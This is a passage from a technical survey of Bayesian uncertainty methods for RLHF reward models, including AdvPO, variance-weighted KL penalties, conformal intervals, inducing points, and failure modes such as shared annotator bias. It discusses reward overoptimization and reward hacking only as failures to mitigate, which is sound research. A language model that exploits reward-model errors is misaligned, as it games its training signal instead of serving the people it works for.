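If M⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of the weights, then φᵀM⁻¹g is the covariance between the error in this response's score and the error in the average lead. AdvPO therefore penalizes a response to the extent that the error in its score is shared across the language model's responses.

Suppose two responses have embeddings (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), with M = I, b = 1 and no references. Each score has standard deviation 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The language model writes each response half the time. Penalizing each response separately lowers the average reward by 1. This uses a different worst-case head for each response, ŵ − (1, 0) for the first and ŵ − (0.5, 0.87) for the second, but the true reward can have only one head. The average embedding is (0.75, 0.43), which has length 0.87, so under any single head in the ellipsoid the average reward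 falls by at most 0.87.

| Correlation of the errors | Separate penalties | AdvPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the separate penalties for the same b. A smaller penalty is not an advantage in itself, since a developer could shrink the separate penalties by lowering their coefficient. The more important difference is that AdvPO penalizes shared errors more than unrelated ones. In a batch of 64 responses with u = 1 and unrelated errors, it subtracts b/8 from each score. If all 64 share the same error, it subtracts the full b. AdvPO therefore mainly penalizes a drift in the whole output, such as longer answers to every prompt. An exploit that works on a single prompt gets a reduced penalty unless its uncertainty is far above that of the other responses.

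### The role of reference responses

With references, φᵀM⁻¹g is a response's covariance with the language model's current output minus its covariance with the references, so AdvPO gives a response that resembles the references a smaller penalty or even a bonus. The total penalty is zero when the output and the references have the same average embedding. Errors common to both also cancel, as they do in any reward difference. Without references, g would be the average embedding of the output, and AdvPO would penalize any response that resembles that output.

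References can be responses that people approved or responses from the language model before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that using references keeps training from becoming too pessimistic, provided the references' average true reward is positive. A developer cannot check this condition, because comparisons between responses do not determine which reward counts as zero, so in practice the references need to be good answers.

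### Uncertainty as true and estimated rewards diverge

In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues used gold reward models with 13 billion parameters to label training pairs from two datasets, Anthropic HH and TL;DR (Reddit posts with summaries). They then added random errors to 30% of the labels. They fitted a 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model to the resulting labels and trained a language model against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They left out the KL penalty to provoke overoptimization.

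On both datasets, u rose as the gap between the estimated reward and the gold reward grew. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, with a similar total size, tracked this gap less well. On TL;DR, it did not rise steadily with the gap, and an ensemble of five models did no better than one of three.

This is a fairly weak test. Both the gap and the uncertainty tend to grow during training, so anything that increases with the number of steps would appear to detect overoptimization. A stronger test would compare responses from the same step and check whether those with larger u have larger errors.

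Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process on the embeddings of 2,000 randomly chosen training examples. It did about as well as u on Anthropic HH. They preferred u because, on TL;DR, the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the estimated and gold rewards still agreed. This early rise may not be an error, because a reward model can score an unfamiliar response correctly.

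The gold reward eventually fell on both datasets with ordinary PPO but stayed high with AdvPO. The language model also remained closer to its starting point under AdvPO.

### Win rates with human preferences

Next, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model on the original human choices and restored the KL penalty, with β = 0.05. GPT-4 compared the resulting language models' answers in both orders. When its two judgments conflicted or the result was a tie, three people voted. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost on 200 Anthropic HH prompts and 100 TL;DR posts. The rest were ties.

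| Opponent | Anthropic HH: won / lost | TL;DR: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with references | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| Penalty from u for each response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Penalty from three 3B reward models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Penalty from five sets of adapters | 65.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost in every comparison, but the references account for much of its lead on TL;DR. It led plain PPO by 57 points, but it led PPO with references, which subtracts the reference's reward and ignores uncertainty, by only 16. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as that 55 to 39 result about one time in eight. AdvPO also led its own version without references by 57 points, the same as its lead over plain PPO, so the ellipsoid penalty alone may have added little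 on this dataset.

The evidence that u can replace a small ensemble is somewhat better. When each was used as a separate penalty, u beat the three-model ensemble by 64% to 26% on TL;DR and by 39.5% to 31% on Anthropic HH.

The choice of checkpoints may have favored AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest estimated reward on validation prompts, but for AdvPO they kept one with a high reward whose uncertainty was not continually rising. When PPO overoptimizes the reward model, the checkpoint with the highest estimated reward can be a poor one, so using the uncertainty u to decide when to stop PPO might have achieved part of AdvPO's gain.

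### A penalty set by the KL coefficient

AdvPO has to tune b, and penalties for separate responses have to tune their own coefficient. Hahami and colleagues derive a value for the latter. They imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, at a price of β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

−β log E[e^(−r/β)].

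For a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β), the mean minus a variance penalty whose coefficient depends only on β. For an ensemble, the expression approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. Two common ways to combine an ensemble's scores, taking the mean and taking the minimum, are therefore limiting cases of this expression.

With β = 0.05, the coefficient is 10. If the estimated standard deviation is twice too large, the penalty is four times too large, so this rule depends heavily on calibration. The Gaussian formula can also penalize too heavily. If eight members of an ensemble score a response at 2 and two score it at −2, then with β = 0.25 the exact expression gives −1.6 and the Gaussian formula gives −3.9, which is lower than any member's score.

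This adversary acts on each response separately, so it can assume errors that no single reward function would produce together. Hahami and colleagues also show that the sign reverses if e^(r/β) is treated as the probability that a response is optimal. Averaging over the uncertainty in r then adds σ²/(2β) to the mean reward. Subtracting the variance is therefore a choice to guard against errors, and the Bayesian calculation alone does not require it. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test which penalty trains better language models.

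### Variance inside the KL penalty

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the score unchanged and multiply the KL penalty by the variance. They maximize the average of

r̂ − βσ² log(π/π₀),

so raising the probability of an uncertain response costs more. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(π/π₀) = (r̂ − ν)/(βσ²) − 1,

where ν makes the probabilities add up to one. If two responses have equal scores, equal starting probabilities and variances of 0.5 and 4, the more certain one ends up with a probability of 78% when β = 1.

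The published solution, in which π is proportional to π₀ exp(r̂/(βσ²)), omits ν, which cancels only if all variances are equal. If two responses had the same score, this formula would give the more certain one a probability of 97% when that score was 2 and 3% when it was −2, although comparisons cannot distinguish these cases. The experiments do not depend on the formula because the training algorithm uses the objective directly.

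Banerjee and colleagues tested seven combinations of language model and reward model. For each combination, they trained 80 language models with each method. The rewards for GPT-2 came from an ensemble of ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each. The rewards for the other language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, came from larger language models, which gave a range for how a diverse population would rate a text's aesthetic value.

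The average true reward did not differ significantly between the methods in any combination, but the variance of the 80 results was 2.5 to 9 times smaller with the weighted penalty. The share of runs that ended below the starting model fell from 29% to 5% for GPT-2, and from 18–48% to 6–41% for the other combinations.

A stronger KL penalty could explain part of this. A response with a range of 20 points has a variance of 33, so its weighted penalty is 33 times the ordinary one. A language model that barely moves from its starting point will also vary little between runs. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the ratio of the two methods' variances fell from 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to the responses' variances becoming more alike, but the average KL penalty shrank at the same time. A control run that multiplied every response's penalty by the average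 variance would separate the two explanations. The stated ranges also describe disagreement between people, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

### Conformal intervals in place of a Gaussian variance

Pan and colleagues widen their intervals with a form of conformal prediction, which does not assume that rewards are Gaussian. Their reward model, UARM, learns from numeric labels and predicts quantiles for each response. These quantiles divide the possible rewards into bins that should be equally likely to contain the label. For each held-out example, Pan and colleagues find the smallest number *k* for which the narrowest run of *k* adjacent bins contains the label. They then choose the *k* that covers 90% of the examples. The interval for a new response is its own narrowest run of *k* adjacent bins.

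These intervals contain at least 90% of new labels on average if the new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning breaks that condition by changing the responses. The width also reflects label noise and, unlike the variance under an RBF kernel, does not necessarily grow on unfamiliar text.

To use the intervals in GRPO, UARM converts each width into a noise variance nᵢ. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the variance S of the true rewards. Each response's advantage is then

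S/(S + nᵢ) × (rᵢ − μ)/√S,

where μ is the group's mean score. In the earlier example of the "brief and practical tip", suppose the padded response has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1. Its advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. The useful tip still has a negative advantage, −0.22 instead of −0.15, because the padded response counts fully in the mean of 9.0. A mean that gave less weight to noisy scores would make the tip's advantage positive.

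UARM's conversion from interval widths also makes the noise variance four times too large. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 and squares the result, but for a Gaussian the full width is 3.29 standard deviations.

Pan and colleagues compared UARM with other methods, evaluating each on the half of the test responses for which its uncertainty was lowest. The table shows the percentage of the variance in the labels that the predictions explained.

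| Dataset | Random half | Best alternative | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35.7 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 56.3 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.0 | 95.5 | 98.5 |

Each method makes its own predictions and selects its own half, so the figures reflect both the accuracy of the rewards and the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Pan and colleagues list a Bayesian last-layer method among the baselines but report no result for it, so it can't be compared with a Gaussian variance. They also don't report training a language model with the new advantages, so the effect of UARM on overoptimization remains untested.

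## What limits these methods for large language models

The table compares nine uses of a Bayesian variance, starting with the exact formulas.

| Case | Data | Features | Posterior | Use of the variance | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (Li and colleagues) | Steps already expanded, no labels | Embeddings of steps | Exact | Exploration bonus | Beat majority voting on 4 of 8 test sets |
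| Passage search (Kim and colleagues) | Numeric scores from an LLM | Text embeddings, RBF kernel | Exact | Choosing passages to score | NDCG for the top 50 rose from 29.3 to 41.6 on TravelDest |
| Text optimization (Menet and colleagues) | Numeric scores | Fixed features, linear kernel | Exact | Exploration bonus in training | Best scores on all three tasks |
| Robot trajectories (Bıyık and colleagues) | Human choices | 2 to 10 numbers, RBF kernel | Laplace | Choosing questions | 74% accuracy, against 62% with random questions |
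| Label selection (Zhao and Jun) | Human choices | Frozen embeddings | Laplace | Choosing comparisons | Better predictions than five alternatives |
| Benchmark (*RewardUQ*) | Comparisons | Frozen embeddings | Laplace, simplified | Marking confident predictions | Highest ranking score in most settings |
| Preference model (Xu and colleagues) | Human choices | Trained 8B backbone, cosine features | Laplace | Routing pairs to a judge | 90.6% accuracy, against 88.2% with random routing |
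| Best-of-n (Yang and colleagues) | Choices by a gold model | Gradients of adapter weights | Laplace, factored | Penalty on scores | Smaller fall in gold reward at large n |
| Reinforcement learning (Zhang and colleagues) | Human choices | Last-layer embeddings | Numeric-label formula applied to choices | Penalty in training | Won 31% and lost 20% against PPO |

The exact posteriors all come from small problems, where each model covers one search, query or task. General reward models learn from comparisons across many prompts, so their posteriors are approximate. The computation is manageable for linear heads, but errors that the variance doesn't capture are harder to deal with.

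### Memory and computing time

A Gaussian process on reward differences needs a kernel matrix with one row and one column per comparison. This matrix would take about 31 GB in double precision for the 62,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, and about 5.4 petabytes for the 26 million pairs used to train the Skywork reward models. Bayesian linear regression on a 4,096-entry embedding needs a precision matrix that takes 67 MB in single precision, however many comparisons there are.

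Factorizing an n × n kernel matrix takes about n³/3 operations. At 10 trillion operations per second, that is 8 seconds for 62,000 pairs and almost 19 years for 26 million. Using the exact kernel matrix is therefore practical for UltraFeedback, even though the Laplace approximation factorizes it several times. At the same speed, building the precision matrix from 26 million pairs takes less than two minutes.

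Computing the embeddings takes far longer than building the precision matrix. A backbone performs about two operations per weight for each token, so with 8 billion weights and 1,000 tokens per pair, embedding UltraFeedback takes nearly half a million times as many operations. On a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second, embedding UltraFeedback takes about 80 minutes, and embedding 26 million pairs takes 24 days. A developer who trains a linear head on a frozen backbone needs these embeddings anyway, so the variance adds little computation.

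### Inducing points

Inducing points make larger Gaussian processes affordable. The developer chooses m inputs to represent the full training set and replaces the kernel k(φ, φ′) with

k_u(φ)ᵀK_u⁻¹k_u(φ′),

where k_u(φ) contains the kernel values between φ and the inducing points, and K_u contains those among the inducing points. The main computation then grows with nm² instead of n³. With 500 inducing points, K_u takes only 2 MB.

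This formula assumes that the rewards at the inducing points determine the reward everywhere else. Suppose there is a single inducing point and a response two length scales away from it has a label of 1. With an RBF kernel, prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, the predictions for that same response are:

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Inducing point, simplest version | 0.15 | 0.02 |
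| Inducing point, corrected variance | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Far from the inducing points, the simplest inducing-point approximation gives a poor prediction with very little uncertainty. Variational methods use a corrected version that adds back the prior variance the inducing points do not account for. This prevents false confidence, but a label in such a region still has almost no effect on the prediction, so the model loses detail there.

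One remedy is to add a second approximation for local detail, such as one that uses only the nearest training examples. Another is to use enough inducing points. Simpson and Gurevych got good rankings with 500 points, but they had only 1,052 arguments. In UltraFeedback, 500 points would be less than 1% of the pairs, and many topics would have no inducing point nearby.

### Small variance around a wrong function

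A linear head avoids these costs, but its variance can become very small even if the reward is not linear in the embedding. For numeric labels, this follows from adding up the variances at the n training points. The sum is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of A⁻¹ΦᵀΦ. Since ΦᵀΦ = σ²(A − αI),

Σᵢ φᵢᵀA⁻¹φᵢ = σ²(d − α tr A⁻¹) ≤ σ²d.

The average variance of the fitted reward at the training points is therefore at most σ²d/n. With d = 4,096 and n = 62,000, that is about 0.07σ². The derivation uses neither the labels nor the true reward function, so the bound holds no matter how badly a linear function fits.

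Suppose the true reward is 1 − t², where t is a response's length relative to the ideal. The training data contain equal numbers of short, medium and long responses, with t = −1, 0 and 1, so their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. A linear head with a constant and t as its features fits a flat line at 0.33, which overrates short and long responses by 0.33 and underrates medium ones by 0.67. With 62,000 labels and label noise of σ = 0.5, the typical posterior standard deviation is only about 0.003. Estimating σ² from the data raises this to 0.004, which is still far smaller than the errors.

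Optimization makes the error worse. At t = 3 the model still predicts 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.008, while the true reward is −8.

For comparisons, the same derivation limits the average of p(1 − p)v(z) over the training pairs to d/n. If all the pairs are ties, the average variance of a reward difference is at most 4d/n. This gives a standard deviation of up to 0.51 for 62,000 pairs and up to 0.025 for 26 million. The first is not negligible, but the second is small. As the dataset grows, errors from the choice of model matter more than the uncertainty the formula measures.

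### Recalibration and better features

A developer can compare predictions with held-out labels and multiply all variances by a constant so that they match the observed errors on average. In the length example, the variance is still wrong for each kind of response. Medium responses have a scaled standard deviation of 0.33 and an error of 0.67, while short and long ones have a scaled standard deviation of 0.53 and an error of 0.33. Medium responses get the smallest variance because they lie in the middle of the data, even though their errors are the largest.

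The best evidence for recalibration comes from Yang and colleagues' experiments with temperature scaling. But scaling by a single constant cannot identify which responses have the largest errors. Identifying them requires features that represent the reward better, and the strongest evidence for such features is the improvement *RewardUQ* reports with backbones already trained as reward models. An RBF kernel can also model curved reward functions, but training the backbone and kernel together risks feature collapse.

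Labels can be improved too. Hahami and colleagues recommend recording how confident annotators are and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. They suggest asking AI annotators for a confidence score.

How confidence is recorded probably matters more than the choice of loss. If an annotator is 70% sure and always records only the response they favor, the data suggest 100% certainty. If the label is 0.7 instead, both the Brier score and the usual logarithmic loss are lowest at a prediction of 70%. The recommendation also depends on the stated confidence being accurate.

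### Errors close to the training data

A response can be wrong and still have an embedding close to that of a good training example. Suppose the embedding of a solution with one wrong digit lies a tenth of a length scale from that of a correct training solution labeled 1. With an RBF kernel and noise variance 0.1, the model predicts a reward of 0.90 for the wrong solution and 0.91 for the correct one, with variances of 0.10 and 0.09, so a developer would not notice the error from either the reward or the variance.

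An uncertainty penalty can steer optimization toward mistakes that look ordinary. If the penalty lowers the scores of unusual responses, these mistakes may have the highest remaining scores. *RewardUQ* warns that attackers could target accurate uncertainty estimates, although it identifies no significant risk from current methods.

The most promising remedy is to combine several signals, such as the variance, a program that checks calculations, and a separate model with different features. Keller and colleagues' robot experiment supports this indirectly, because heads with different inputs detected different errors.

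Each additional signal also increases the number of false alarms. Three independent checks that each flag 5% of good responses would together flag 14%. Adding a small ensemble may not help much. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%, and note that ensemble members can share the same failures.

### A bias that all annotators share

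Suppose the reward should depend only on quality, with a weight of 1, but every annotator also gives length a weight of 0.5. In each training pair, the responses differ by one unit in both quality and length, and the higher-quality response is longer half the time. As the number of pairs grows, the fitted length weight approaches 0.5, although it should be 0.

| Comparisons | Standard deviation of the length weight | Error in standard deviations |
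|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 21 |
| 62,000 | 0.009 | 53 |

More labels make the model more certain of the wrong weight. With 62,000 comparisons, the model predicts that a response one unit worse but four units longer than another will score 1.0 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the longer response would stay ahead even after subtracting ten standard deviations.

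Real reward models show similar biases. The model that Xu and colleagues trained did worse than guessing on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style can mislead a reward model. They note that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong reward model, gets only 46.6% of it right.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to remove such biases with a sparse model. Their reward is θᵀΦ, where θ contains the strength of each factor in a response and Φ contains weights that all responses share. Both are uncertain and non-negative, with priors that push most entries toward zero. They expect a model limited to a few factors to drop those that reflect superficial features. They report less overoptimization and better results on unfamiliar data than strong baselines.

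Sparsity can remove accidental correlations, but it is unlikely to remove a bias that runs through all the labels. In the example, dropping length from the model would lower the log likelihood of the 62,000 choices by about 1,500. A prior strong enough to outweigh that loss would probably remove useful features too.

A more direct remedy is an audit by people with clear instructions and enough time. If they compared 100 pairs in which the longer response was one unit worse and four units longer, they would prefer the shorter response about 73 times, while the model would predict that they prefer it 27 times. The auditors should also check pairs with low variance, because an audit of only uncertain pairs would miss this error.

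### Outdated posteriors

The precision matrix describes uncertainty only for the embeddings used to build it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a label at (1, 0) left a variance of 0.2 in that direction and 1 in the other. If retraining the backbone swapped the two entries of each embedding, the labeled response would move to (0, 1), and the old matrix would give it a variance of 1 and the unlabeled direction a variance of 0.2.

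The remedy is to recompute the embeddings and the matrix after each change to the backbone, which takes about 80 minutes for UltraFeedback under the earlier assumptions. The need to recompute also limits the savings from running totals. Menet and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning the embeddings during the search. Their program would then have to keep all the earlier texts, because the stored totals would no longer match the new embeddings.

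Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it changes the responses. If the language model shifts from writing responses at (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the variance of their predicted rewards rises from 0.2 to 0.71. This increase is correct, but it will remain until someone labels the new responses. Any recalibration also becomes outdated because the held-out examples no longer resemble what the language model writes.

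Fresh labels address both problems. For a direction with prior variance 1, 36 comparisons between tied responses that differ by one unit along it would reduce the variance to 0.1. A real batch might need more comparisons, since selection rules often choose redundant ones. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators so that the training data cover the language model's current outputs, but they did not test this. The best evidence that updating helps comes from Menet and colleagues, who added a true score in every round, although their scores were numeric and exact.

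Scores from different rounds of training may also have different zero points. Li and colleagues' training method sets the average reward of the previous round's responses to zero, so the same score can mean something different in the next round.

### Annotators with different standards

A single reward function assumes that all annotators follow the same standard equally closely. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, relax the second part of this assumption. They multiply the reward difference by a scale s that depends on the annotator's background:

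P(y preferred to y′) = logistic(s × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

An annotator with a large scale s usually picks the response with the higher reward. One with s = 0 chooses at random, and a negative s reverses the preferences. The reward is linear in a fixed embedding, and training alternates between updating the reward weights and the scales.

Uncertainty about the annotators' scales increases the variance of the reward. Suppose the reward has a single weight w, the responses in every pair differ by 1 in the feature that w multiplies, and every annotator has a scale s of 1, but only half of the scales are known. The other annotators' choices depend only on the product sw, so they give no information about w alone, and its variance is twice what it would be if all the scales were known. With thousands of weights the effect is usually much smaller, because these annotators still help determine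 the weights relative to one another.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to PRISM, a dataset with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons and used 2,048-entry embeddings from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Annotators aged 55 to 64 had a scale 0.28 higher than the baseline group, while those unsure whether they had used a language model had a scale 0.08 lower.

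The published intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all comparisons as independent, even though each person supplied about 28 on average. If each person's comparisons all shared the same error, the intervals would be about five times as wide. The age effect would still differ clearly from zero, but the small effect of fluent English (0.009, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.014) would not.

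To get intervals for reward differences, Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two scores, on the grounds that different language models wrote the responses. But both scores use the same fitted weights, so part of the error cancels in the difference, which the sum doesn't account for.

To test whether the uncertainty is useful, they generated 128 responses to each of 805 prompts. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a version that picks the response with the highest lower confidence bound, and repeated the comparison for three variants of best-of-n that already included another penalty. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the chosen responses. Using the lower bound gave better results in 17 of 20 comparisons across different values of n. Without any other penalty, it raised the score by 0.7% to 2.2%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of modeling annotators,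 so the gains could come from penalizing uncertainty in general.

The model also assumes that everyone shares the same reward function. Suppose half the annotators want long answers, with a length weight of 1, and the other half want short ones, with a weight of −1. After 10,000 comparisons between responses that differ only by one unit of length, a single model would estimate a weight of 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.02, even though no annotator has a weight near 0.

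Labels from each user could fix this, but more labels from the same mixed group would not. CUPID already learns from each user separately, though it only has to choose among a few dozen language models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations supplied when the model is used. With so few examples per user, the prior strongly influences the predictions, so a prior learned from the majority could still make them confident but wrong for someone with unusual preferences.
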